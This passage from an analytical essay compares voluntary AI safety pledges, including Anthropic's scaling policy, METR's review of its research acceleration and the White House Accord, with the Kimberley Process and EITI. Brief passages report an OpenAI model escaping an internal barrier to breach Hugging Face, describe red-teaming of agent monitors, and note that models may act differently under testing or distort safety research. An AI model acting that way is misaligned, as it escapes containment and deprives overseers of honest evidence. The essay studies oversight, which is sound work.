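About once a year Anthropic also commissions an outsider to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Certifiers in the chemical industry's reformed Responsible Care programme made similar checks, and researchers found no discernible effect on pollution or accidents.

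### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In its most ambitious check, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If a company's models help build their successors, dangerous abilities may develop faster than anyone can prepare for them.

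Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to its estimate and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal figures on training, computing power and headcount. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance. In October Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

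METR's staff mostly agreed that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. In one of their main measurements, scores on a composite of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

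The staff were confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change. They roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate has doubled, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old pace.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and used it to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described its cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, say where it had relied on redacted evidence and describe much of what was missing. Anthropic's reason is serious, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could make the race faster. But the redactions also prevent other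 evaluators from checking METR's reasoning, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The redactions matter less for a separate finding about what Anthropic told the public. In its August Risk Report, the company wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in the private version that METR read. There it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two".

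Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if the company observes or expects AI progress to run at double its earlier rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of ordinary progress in one. For example, if training resources and better methods together normally multiply a model's effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81 in a year.

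METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Crossing it is one of the two conditions that make outside review compulsory. Anthropic could therefore put off a compulsory review by judging that it was still just under the threshold, although in this case it had invited METR's review anyway.

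On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It isn't clear how much METR's findings contributed. Anthropic had been measuring the same trend, and its policy had always counted expected as well as observed acceleration. Outside review is now compulsory for any significantly redacted Risk Report that covers such a model.

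METR depends on Anthropic for access, though not for fees. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a trial assessment of several companies, METR wrote that the need for good working relationships had influenced how it designed the process and how hard it fought redactions. It also wrote that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and that it had avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

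However, METR has criticised Anthropic in public and kept its access. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey that Anthropic cited as evidence had too small a sample and questions that were too coarse. Three months later, METR had people inside the company. If the Brazilian prosecutors are right, Vale treated its reluctant engineers very differently. Still, Anthropic could stop tolerating criticism, and a company less interested in outside opinion could decline to invite anyone.

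### Auditors under the White House Accord

The Accord of September 2026 extends the idea of outside checks to six AI companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and stop models from gaining unauthorized access to systems. An internal team should check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems it finds, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company acts on them.

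The board committee is a sensible addition, because an auditor who reports only to the managers running a product launch is in much the same position as an engineer who reports to the managers of a mine. Directors who have seen a bad report in writing will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know. But they are still directors of the company, and the Accord creates no new legal duty to follow the auditor's advice. President Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

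Reuters reported in December that the six companies must hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but that the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. An auditor hired in December 2026 would therefore agree to judge controls before the standards for them are settled. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, so they may influence the tests they must pass. Mascellino's account mentions no rule on who pays the auditors, how often a company should change them or whether the public will see their findings. The tailings standard addressed how often companies should change auditors only after a dam collapse had killed 270 people.

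It is also unclear who will do the reviews. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing its Risk Reports. METR has already worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. If only a few evaluators have the skills, they will keep working for the same clients, as a handful of engineering firms did in Brazilian mining. Large accounting and consulting firms could fill the gap quickly, but most would have to learn the subject on the job. Illinois will require independent audits by law from 2028, which should at least create steady demand for qualified auditors.

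### What an AI auditor can measure

Some AI promises are easy to audit. An outsider can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, who approved a release and how many people have access to the model weights. An evaluator can also attack a safeguard to see whether it holds, as METR has done with the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. If a tester gets a harmful action past the monitor, the test has clearly exposed a fault, and the company can fix it and invite the tester back. If the tester fails, that proves less, because a more skilled attacker might succeed.

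Abilities are harder to judge. Benchmarks work best where a task has a clear answer, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of METR's evidence came from such tasks. It is uncertain how far the results apply to open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment to run next. Staff estimates don't settle the question. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Both estimates could be right, because a researcher who prepares ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for the computers to run them, and all ten may fail.

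Measuring risk is harder still. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated the dam's factor of safety and had a recommended minimum to compare it with, so outsiders could later see that the dam had fallen short. AI auditors have no agreed way to calculate the chance that a model will help someone make a pathogen, and no agreed limit on that chance. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, so it asks for a strong argument that the model is safe. Competent reviewers can disagree about whether an argument is strong, and a company that dislikes one reviewer's answer can look for another reviewer. The best available protection against that is for reviewers to publish written reasons, as Anthropic asks its reviewers to do.

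The models may also interfere with the evidence. Anthropic warns that AI systems may get better at recognising tests and behaving differently during them, and that models doing much of the research behind a risk assessment could conceal or distort its results. An auditor would need to know which of the company's logs and analyses a model had produced, and to repeat the important ones with tools the model could not alter. That takes deeper access than METR had in 2026, when it worked from the company's records and interviews.

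## Penalties and who can impose them

A critical review changes little unless somebody can penalize the member for what the reviewers found. Governments in the Kimberley Process can shut a country out of the legal diamond trade, and the EITI Board can suspend or expel a member. Nobody has similar power over the companies that signed the AI pledges, so any penalty for breaking one has to come from outside the pledges.

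### How the Kimberley Process removes a country

The Kimberley Process has no court and cannot fine anyone. Its one serious penalty is to stop recognising a country's certificates, which obliges the other members to turn away that country's rough diamonds. In July 2004 it imposed this penalty on the Republic of Congo, the smaller neighbour of the Democratic Republic of Congo.

The Republic of Congo had joined the year before because its regulations met the requirements on paper, according to Global Witness (2004). It was exporting about 5 million carats a year. A review team led by South Africa visited with the government's consent and saw no evidence of diamond production, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Republic of Congo Dropped from 'Clean' Diamond List*. Reuters later put the exports at more than 100 times the country's estimated output, which implies that it mined fewer than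 50,000 carats a year. Most of the stones probably came from the neighboring Democratic Republic of Congo, where diamonds had helped pay for a war that ended in 2003.

Canada, which held the chair, announced the removal on 9 July. The announcement did not bind customs officers until members acted on it under their own laws. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1459/2004* (2004) replaced the list of participants with one that left the country out. The regulation took effect on 17 August, 39 days after the announcement.

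The ban also applied only to members. Global Witness (2005) found that Lebanese customs had recorded $156 million of rough diamonds from the Republic of Congo. Lebanon was outside the scheme too, and trade between two non-members broke no Kimberley rule. But Lebanon wanted to join, and Global Witness used the figure to question whether it should.

Members readmitted the Republic of Congo in November 2007, and the chair credited "a very serious domestic effort" (Deibert, 2007, *Blood Diamonds No Longer Congo-Brazzaville's Best Friend*). This is the scheme's clearest success with a penalty, because members removed a country for a fault that outsiders could measure and took it back after the government had tightened its controls.

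The threat of removal can be enough to make a member improve its controls. In 2006 Kimberley Process members worried that diamonds from rebel-held parts of Côte d'Ivoire were passing through Ghana. They agreed a package of measures with Ghana instead of suspending it. A year later, Kimberley Process (2007) reported that Ghana was licensing miners, monitoring exports and producing accurate figures, and members relaxed their supervision.

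### Eleven years of embargo in the Central African Republic

In March 2013 the Séléka rebel coalition overthrew the government of the Central African Republic. The Kimberley chair first asked members for extra vigilance, and on 23 May the scheme suspended the country. Nobody objected, and Kimberley Process (2013) lists 19 participants, including Russia and Ukraine, that supported the decision in writing.

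The case fitted the definition of a conflict diamond, though the Kimberley Process had not always applied the definition that way. François Bozizé had also used diamonds to help finance a revolt in the same country, and took power in 2003. The Kimberley Process suspended the country for two months and then readmitted it. *A Blunt Tool for a Delicate Task* (Beevor, 2024) explains that Bozizé was by then the president, so the diamonds no longer belonged to a rebel movement.

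Diggers kept mining after the 2013 suspension, and smugglers took over the trade. UN investigators estimated that smugglers had moved 140,000 carats, worth $24 million, out of the country by October 2014. In May 2014, Belgian officials seized 6,634 carats that had reached an Antwerp company through Kinshasa and Dubai. The parcel had a Kimberley certificate naming the Democratic Republic of Congo as its origin, which helped hide where the diamonds came from.

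Members adopted rules for a partial reopening in 2015. Eight districts in the south-west regained the right to export, in stages, once the government controlled them, rebels had stopped interfering, people could move safely and officials could trace the stones. Legal exports barely recovered at first. They were 365,917 carats in 2012 and 11,526 in 2018, according to a study on LandLinks, the US aid agency's research site on land and resource rights. The US Geological Survey estimated that miners had dug about 330,000 carats in 2017. If output was similar in 2018, more than 95% of it left the country illegally. Before the embargo, smugglers took 10% to 20%, or less, according to estimates Beevor collected.

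The rules for legal exports gave smugglers an advantage. A miner may work for months without finding a stone, so a buyer usually pays for food and equipment in advance in return for a share of the finds. Buyers who sold legally had to wait for a Kimberley monitoring team to approve each parcel, sometimes for one to three months, with their money tied up in the stones. Smugglers paid at once and could offer more per stone because they had not paid for the miners' food and equipment. Miners who learned the smugglers' prices began to suspect the buyers who had funded them of cheating.

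In 2019 the monitors switched to checking photographs of diamonds that had already left. A former member of the monitoring team told Beevor that the pictures were often poor and arrived months late, after dealers had dispersed the stones.

The embargo was not the only cause. Militias had driven many Muslim diamond buyers into Cameroon, where some kept buying from across the border, and airport police in Bangui had stopped punishing smugglers. Comparing 2012 with 2018 therefore can't separate the effects of the suspension from those of the war. Legal exports recovered to 118,044 carats in 2022, still less than a third of their prewar level.

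IPIS's *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic*, based on interviews with miners, traders and officials, concluded that the diamond embargo had often hurt miners more than armed groups. Legal and illegal buyers both paid less for stones from a banned country. Many miners switched to gold, which no embargo covered, and gold increasingly funded the fighting.

The UN could target individual companies. In August 2015 it imposed sanctions on Badica, a leading Central African diamond buyer, and on its Antwerp sister company, which had received the seized parcel. Former UN investigators told Beevor that other firms had also bought from rebels but that only Badica's case could be proved. Badica agreed to train its staff and check its sources, but the UN did not lift the sanctions until 2021. The Kimberley Process can't sanction companies because its members are countries. When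 it punishes a government for what some dealers did, honest dealers lose their market too.

Kimberley Process members lifted the embargo on the Central African Republic in Dubai in November 2024, and most of the room stood and cheered, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic*. Since then the scheme has not classed any country's stones as conflict diamonds. IPIS considered the decision political because Russia had first put it on the agenda and armed groups were still exploiting diamonds in the north-east. In the week of the decision, the EITI suspended the country and the UN extended its peacekeeping mission there.

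JCK reported that a Central African official later proposed that the chair also consider suspending members that promote rival certification systems, such as the one the G7 group of rich democracies was developing to keep out Russian diamonds.

### Marange

Prospectors began digging for diamonds at Marange, in eastern Zimbabwe, in 2006. On 27 October 2008 the army moved in to take the fields from them. Troops in helicopters fired machine guns at unarmed miners, and soldiers shot at people in nearby villages without warning. They killed more than 200 civilians in three weeks, according to Human Rights Watch (2009), which also documented torture and forced labour afterwards.

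A Kimberley review mission visited the following summer. The team saw soldiers overseeing illegal miners washing gravel, and heard first-hand accounts of killings and rapes. It also found a gap of 470,084 carats in the 2008 figures, equal to 59% of Zimbabwe's production (Golan, 2009, *Final KP Review Mission Report Calls Zimbabwe to Suspend Self from KP*). Because soldiers and officials were involved, the team held the state responsible for the smuggling. It recommended that Zimbabwe suspend itself, and that Kimberley members consider a suspension of at least six months.

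The plenary in Namibia that November refused to suspend Zimbabwe. Human Rights Watch reported that Israel and Canada argued for suspension, while South Africa, Namibia, Tanzania, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Russia backed Zimbabwe. Members instead agreed to a work plan that Zimbabwe had proposed. Under the plan, the army would withdraw in phases, with no set dates, and a monitor would have to approve every shipment from Marange.

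Zimbabwe therefore lost the right to export Marange diamonds without the monitor's approval. But the plan put the burden on people inside the country who reported abuses. In May 2010 Farai Maguwu, who ran a local research group, briefed the monitor, Abbey Chikane, about continuing violence and smuggling. Two days later police and intelligence agents raided the group's offices, then beat and detained Maguwu's relatives. He surrendered to protect them. Chikane soon recommended that the scheme certify the diamonds as conflict-free. Human Rights Watch's *Deliberate Chaos* found that soldiers still controlled most of the fields, and quoted a mines official who believed that as much as 60% of the stones were leaving illegally.

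In June 2011 the Kimberley Process chair, Mathieu Yamba of the Democratic Republic of Congo, approved diamond exports from Zimbabwe's Marange fields without waiting for members to agree. The EU brokered a deal among members in Kinshasa that November, after the United States softened its position. The deal let two Marange mines export, with two monitors. Global Witness, which had helped to create the Kimberley Process, left it a month later.

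### Why Zimbabwe kept its place

An Amnesty International official told The Christian Science Monitor that the Kimberley Process had left Zimbabwe alone simply because no rebels were involved. The scheme's definition of conflict diamonds, which covers only those that fund rebels, certainly helped Zimbabwe. Russia's delegation told the 2009 plenary that "at present there are no conflict diamonds in Zimbabwe", which was correct under that definition.

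But the question of whether a soldier can produce a conflict diamond can't be the whole reason members didn't suspend Zimbabwe. They removed the Republic of Congo because its controls did not work and its figures were impossible, and reviewers found failed controls and implausible figures in Zimbabwe too. Members could have suspended Zimbabwe under the ordinary requirements without settling that question.

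The bigger difference was whether other members would defend the accused. Of the five governments that backed Zimbabwe in 2009, four supported suspending the Central African Republic in 2013. Séléka had seized power there only two months before, and no member was willing to object on its behalf. The Republic of Congo was passing off as its own stones that had probably come from a neighbour, which had good reason to want the trade stopped. Zimbabwe had a long-established government and the support of other African producers, any one of which could block a suspension under the consensus rule. The rules provided the same penalty in all three cases, but the scheme could impose it only on a member without allies.

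### The EITI's ladder

The EITI has milder penalties and uses them more often. Its Board can place a country under enhanced scrutiny, a warning stage that may come before suspension. It can suspend a country for missing a reporting deadline, making too little progress or failing the requirements on stakeholder engagement, or because a conflict prevents an important part of the work. If the country does not fix the problem, the Board delists it. The table shows members' status in March 2026, according to the EITI.

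| Step | Countries | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced scrutiny | Madagascar, Tanzania | None stated |
| Suspended | Cameroon, Central African Republic, Mexico | Inadequate stakeholder engagement |
| Suspended | Ethiopia | Missed reporting deadline |
| Suspended | Guatemala | Lack of progress |
| Suspended | São Tomé and Príncipe | None stated |
| Withdrew or delisted | Afghanistan, Azerbaijan, Equatorial Guinea, Honduras, Myanmar, Solomon Islands, United States, Yemen | Not separated in the list |

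Half of the six suspensions concern stakeholder engagement, or how far the government, companies and campaigners take a real part in running the process. Such a suspension could mean that a government harassed its critics, or only that the national group stopped meeting. Still, the Kimberley Process has no equivalent penalty, and Zimbabwe kept its membership after police arrested a campaigner for talking to the scheme's own monitor.

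Poor results alone rarely lead to suspension. Of the fifteen countries on the same list with an overall Validation result of "fairly low", the Board had suspended only Cameroon and put only Madagascar under scrutiny. The other thirteen, including the Netherlands, faced neither measure. The two countries rated "low", Mexico and the Central African Republic, were both under suspension.

A country facing suspension has no automatic veto, since most members do not sit on the Board. The Board can also act on a missed deadline, which takes little judgement and offends few allies. But the penalty is weaker. A suspended government loses some standing with donors and investors, which matters more to a poor country than to Mexico, and a government can leave if it dislikes a ruling, as Azerbaijan did.

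### Late safety reports and what followed

None of the joint AI pledges includes even the EITI's first step. The consequences of breaking a promise therefore have to be inferred from individual cases, and the clearest cases involve documents that companies had promised to publish.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models. Tulsee Doshi, a Google executive, told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already tested the model, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release. Wildeford complained that it contained too little for outsiders to tell whether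 Google was keeping its promises. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them, and the dispute ended there.

Elon Musk's company xAI was later still. Under the Seoul commitments, it was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. It published a draft that month and said a revised version would follow within three months. It missed that deadline, 10 May, without a public explanation. In July xAI released Grok 4 with no safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. Five days after the release, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI published the framework and a model card for Grok 4 in August.

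Google and xAI both eventually published, and the criticism may have hurried them. But an EITI member that misses a reporting deadline can lose its good standing, while both companies kept theirs as signatories because nobody had the authority to suspend them. Google could also argue that it had not broken its 2023 promise, which set no date and did not say whether it covered experimental releases.

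By 2026 the failures were more serious. OpenAI disclosed in August that one of its models had got past an internal barrier meant to keep it off the web and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 29 September The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings raised inside the company months earlier. It is hard to say which promise OpenAI broke, because no pledge stated how securely a company must contain a model under test.

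OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on the same day. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page text names no penalty for a company that ignores it and refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations". *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the six companies already followed several of the practices it recommends. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start".

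### Substitutes for a penalty

Reputational damage is the penalty that AI companies face most often, and it depends on someone noticing the lapse. Journalists reported Google's missing model card within days because its absence was easy to notice, but a neglected safeguard may stay hidden until something goes wrong.

Customers have the most power in principle, as diamond dealers saw when they feared a boycott. But AI is harder to give up than diamonds, which are luxuries bought largely for what they stand for. People buy AI because it does useful work, and a firm that has built its software around one model can't easily stop using it. The Defense Department is large enough to demand a safety report as a condition of its contract, but it signed with xAI when no such report existed.

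Staff know more than customers do and are hard to replace. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported the next year that the team never received it. By then both of the team's leaders had resigned, and one had complained publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". The resignations embarrassed OpenAI, which then dissolved the team. Google's employees won a pledge against weapons work in 2018 but could not hold the company to it in 2025. Staff are better at exposing a broken promise than at enforcing it, and those who resign lose their influence inside the company.

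Investors have shown little alarm. On the day of the Times report, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to more than $2 trillion while warning buyers of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". One sign of pressure in the other direction is that Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

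Selling shares also subjects a company to stricter law on its public statements, which is the most promising of these substitutes. American securities law prohibits misleading statements that matter to investors. After the Brumadinho dam collapse, the regulator used it against Vale over stability certificates, not the dam itself. Shareholders in a listed company can also sue it if a false claim about safety inflated the price they paid.

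Consumer law works in a similar way. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, and it has treated broken privacy promises as deception. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking voluntary promises about users' data, and Facebook accepted a binding order. The commission fined the company only after it broke that order. The $5 billion fine came in 2019, eight years after the first complaint.

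A claim of this kind requires a definite statement that was false or misleading when the company made it, or that the company kept making after it stopped being true. "We test every model for these dangers before release" would qualify. A promise to "work toward" sharing information probably would not, and American courts usually dismiss general optimism about a company's values as "puffery". The law may therefore encourage companies to make fewer or vaguer promises. It also gives nobody a claim against a company that announces in advance that it is weakening its policy.

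## Leaving the regime or rewriting the promise

A government can end its EITI obligations just as openly by leaving. Azerbaijan and the United States left in 2017, and Burkina Faso left in December 2026. All three could still sell their oil, gas or gold to any willing buyer.

### Three exits from the EITI

Azerbaijan published the world's first EITI report in 2005 and in 2009 became the first country to reach compliance, as the government noted in its parting *Statement on future of EITI in Azerbaijan* (2017). But it had also tightened its laws on non-governmental organisations. In October 2016 the Board ruled that Azerbaijan's progress on civil society engagement was not satisfactory and set corrective actions, according to the EITI. On 9 March 2017 the Board found the actions incomplete and suspended the country, which left the next day.

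Shahmar Movsumov, who ran the state oil fund, said "We are leaving an organisation, not the principles" (World Finance's *Azerbaijan withdraws from EITI*), and promised that Azerbaijan would keep disclosing its revenues. That promise did not cover the campaigners' seats on the national group, which the dispute was about. The campaigners called the exit "hasty and emotional", and pointed out that the EITI was about to also ask for the names of company owners, figures for each project, and contracts (Turan's *NGO Coalition Condemns Baku Decision to Leave EITI*). The government may have been avoiding those demands as well as the ruling.

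Leaving EITI was expected to put Azerbaijan's pipeline loans at risk. IntelliNews' *Financing for landmark gas project at risk after Azerbaijan quits EITI* reported that two European development banks were considering up to €4.5 billion for pipelines to carry Azerbaijani gas to Europe, and that such banks used EITI membership as an informal guide. Eurasianet's *Azerbaijan, Dropping Out of Transparency Initiative, Issues Challenge to Foreign Investors* predicted that lenders would have to choose between their human rights conditions and the pipelines. They chose the pipelines, with the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development approving $500 million that October and the European Investment Bank approving €1.5 billion the following February.

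An analysis on the EITI's website had forecast that the exit would make Azerbaijan less attractive to foreign investors, but said Europe's need for the gas might protect the pipelines. In 2019 the state oil fund said Azerbaijan had strengthened its position since leaving (Azernews' *How withdrawal from EITI affected Azerbaijani mining industry?* (2019)). Neither a forecast nor a government's assessment of itself measures the effect of leaving, which would take a comparison with similar countries that stayed.

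The United States cited its legal framework when it left that November. *What does the US exit from EITI mean for developing countries?* (Edwards, 2017) reports that the EITI disputed this reason, and that the Natural Resource Governance Institute said no legal obstacle existed and companies simply did not want to disclose their taxes. American companies no longer had to disclose under the EITI what they paid their own government, though they still had to report in other member countries. A good deal of information remained public, since the Interior Department kept publishing federal revenue data, and Sam Bartlett of the EITI told Edwards that most of the companies were publicly listed and already disclosed much of what the initiative required.

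Bartlett was more worried about the example, since countries such as South Africa and Brazil could now ask why they should join when the United States would not. A Tanzanian member of the EITI Board feared that existing members would leave too. They did not leave in large numbers, and the number of implementing countries rose from 52 at the time to 55 in March 2026. But that count doesn't show whether governments became less afraid of the Board. Meydan TV's *International ambivalence around Azerbaijan’s EITI snafu* had warned that if Azerbaijan left without serious consequence, other governments would have little reason to reform in order to stay.

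Burkina Faso's case looks much like Azerbaijan's. The EITI (2023) found that the country fully met 15 requirements, mostly met 12 and partly met one, but that its political and security situation had deteriorated badly. In a passage reposted by MinesActu, the Board also wrote that fear of state reprisals discouraged people from criticising the authorities. Burkina Faso's finance minister rejected the remarks about civic freedom as unfounded, and complained that since 2023 the initiative had drifted from its job of matching payments with receipts. He wrote to the Board's chair on 3 December 2026, the day the cabinet approved a new Permanent Secretariat for Transparency in the Extractive Sector.

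According to Ghana MMA's *Burkina Faso quits global mining transparency body* (2026), the secretariat will check whether mining companies meet their tax, environmental and local content obligations, and will report to the president and prime minister. The government has not said whether companies or campaigners will have seats. The secretariat could catch a company underpaying the state, but it is much less likely to catch officials taking the money after the company has paid, which the EITI's two sets of books can help expose. Burkina Faso's EITI process also produced a study that estimated illicit flows linked to five minerals at $4.93 billion between 2012 and 2021, about $3 billion of it in gold. Whether anyone will do such a study again depends on the new office. It is too early to know what other effects the exit will have, and the EITI says the country may reapply.

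A diamond producer could not leave so easily, because it would lose nearly all its lawful buyers under the Kimberley ban on trading with outsiders. Venezuela came closest to doing so. It stopped trading under the scheme in 2008, amid criticism of its controls, and did not return until 2016. During those years, its diamonds left through Brazil and Guyana.

Members stay in a regime when leaving would do them serious harm, even if they reject its rules. Russia has stayed in the Kimberley Process and used its veto there. When Azerbaijan left the EITI, the Board did not have to soften its ruling on campaigners to get the country back.

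### When the watchdogs leave

Campaigners have no diamonds to sell, so they lose only their influence over the Kimberley Process when they leave it. Smillie, whose research helped create the scheme, gave up on it in 2009. Global Witness left in December 2011. It said that the scheme had failed to deal with conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire, years of rule-breaking by Venezuela and the violence in Zimbabwe, and that most buyers still could not tell where their diamonds came from. It wanted diamond companies to be required to check their own supply chains.

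IMPACT, then called Partnership Africa Canada, stayed and tried to change the rules from inside. A 2012 attempt to widen the definition of a conflict diamond failed. In 2016 the civil society coalition boycotted the United Arab Emirates' year as chair, saying the country's import standards let illicit stones into the legal trade. The chair and other governments publicly attacked the coalition in return. IMPACT left in December 2017.

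In a briefing that month, IMPACT argued that the certificate gives buyers false confidence by implying that governments can trace stones to where they were mined, when many can't. Campaigners had asked from the start for independent monitors and a permanent secretariat, but at the end of 2017 the scheme had neither. It has since set up a secretariat. IMPACT also said that members rarely carried out the review teams' recommendations, and that the veto had prevented any punitive action since the Republic of Congo's expulsion in 2004. The claim about the veto is overstated, since members suspended the Central African Republic in 2013, an embargo the briefing itself mentions.

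The ten other groups in the coalition stayed. Nine were African, and several worked in countries where people dig for diamonds by hand. A group that leaves can no longer join review visits, argue over draft texts or threaten to leave. Defenders of the scheme could also point to its main result, which IMPACT conceded. By IMPACT's figures, conflict diamonds had fallen from as much as 15% of world production in the 1990s to less than 1%.

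The campaigners' departures damaged the scheme's reputation, because two of the groups that had exposed the trade in conflict diamonds no longer vouched for it. But governments did not follow them out in large numbers, and shipments did not need campaigners' approval. Within a year of IMPACT's departure, the World Diamond Council was asking for a wider definition of conflict diamonds. That may be a sign that the industry felt vulnerable, though campaigners still in the scheme were pressing for the same change.

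### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic has had a similar falling-out. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which the company once counted as its closest ally. Much of the criticism concerns a promise that Anthropic rewrote. A company that can edit its own policy has little reason to renounce it, since rewriting usually does the company less harm than leaving.

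As late as May 2025, Anthropic called its Responsible Scaling Policy "a public commitment" not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company would have to pause if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of ability and the safeguards were not ready. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace an exception to this promise through the policy's versions. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version was much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate.

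Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". That statement is still in version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) listed as current in early December.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
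|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause, unless a rival was crossing the threshold unprotected | Promise to delay only in two situations that depend on rivals | Same, but states that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit |
| Security against state-backed thieves | The company's own obligation at higher thresholds | Recommendation to the industry | Same |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one a model that could replace an entry-level researcher | One threshold: two years of progress in one | Replacement of all research staff, or a doubled pace that AI plausibly helped cause |
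| Reporting | Reports on a model's abilities and safeguards | Overall Risk Report every three to six months | Same, and Anthropic must disclose each redaction |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. What it weakened was its obligation to add stronger ones later.

On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing this research threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the threshold. It had still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. A critic can argue that Anthropic changed the threshold as its model approached it, and Anthropic can answer that the threshold had become impossible to measure.

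Smaller revisions had followed a similar course. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter security standard, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to withstand. Both changes had plausible reasons, but they also made the policy easier to keep just when keeping it had become difficult.

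Some revisions have added oversight. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand outside reviews and to approve the reviewers.

### The argument from collective action

Anthropic's main defence is that no single company can make AI safe. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

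In a post released with the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons from experience. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would alarm other companies and governments into acting, but it turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because newer models had overtaken the ones in the trial before it ended. Meanwhile, the US government had lost interest in safety rules. According to a RAND report, the strongest security standard that Anthropic might have needed was "currently not possible".

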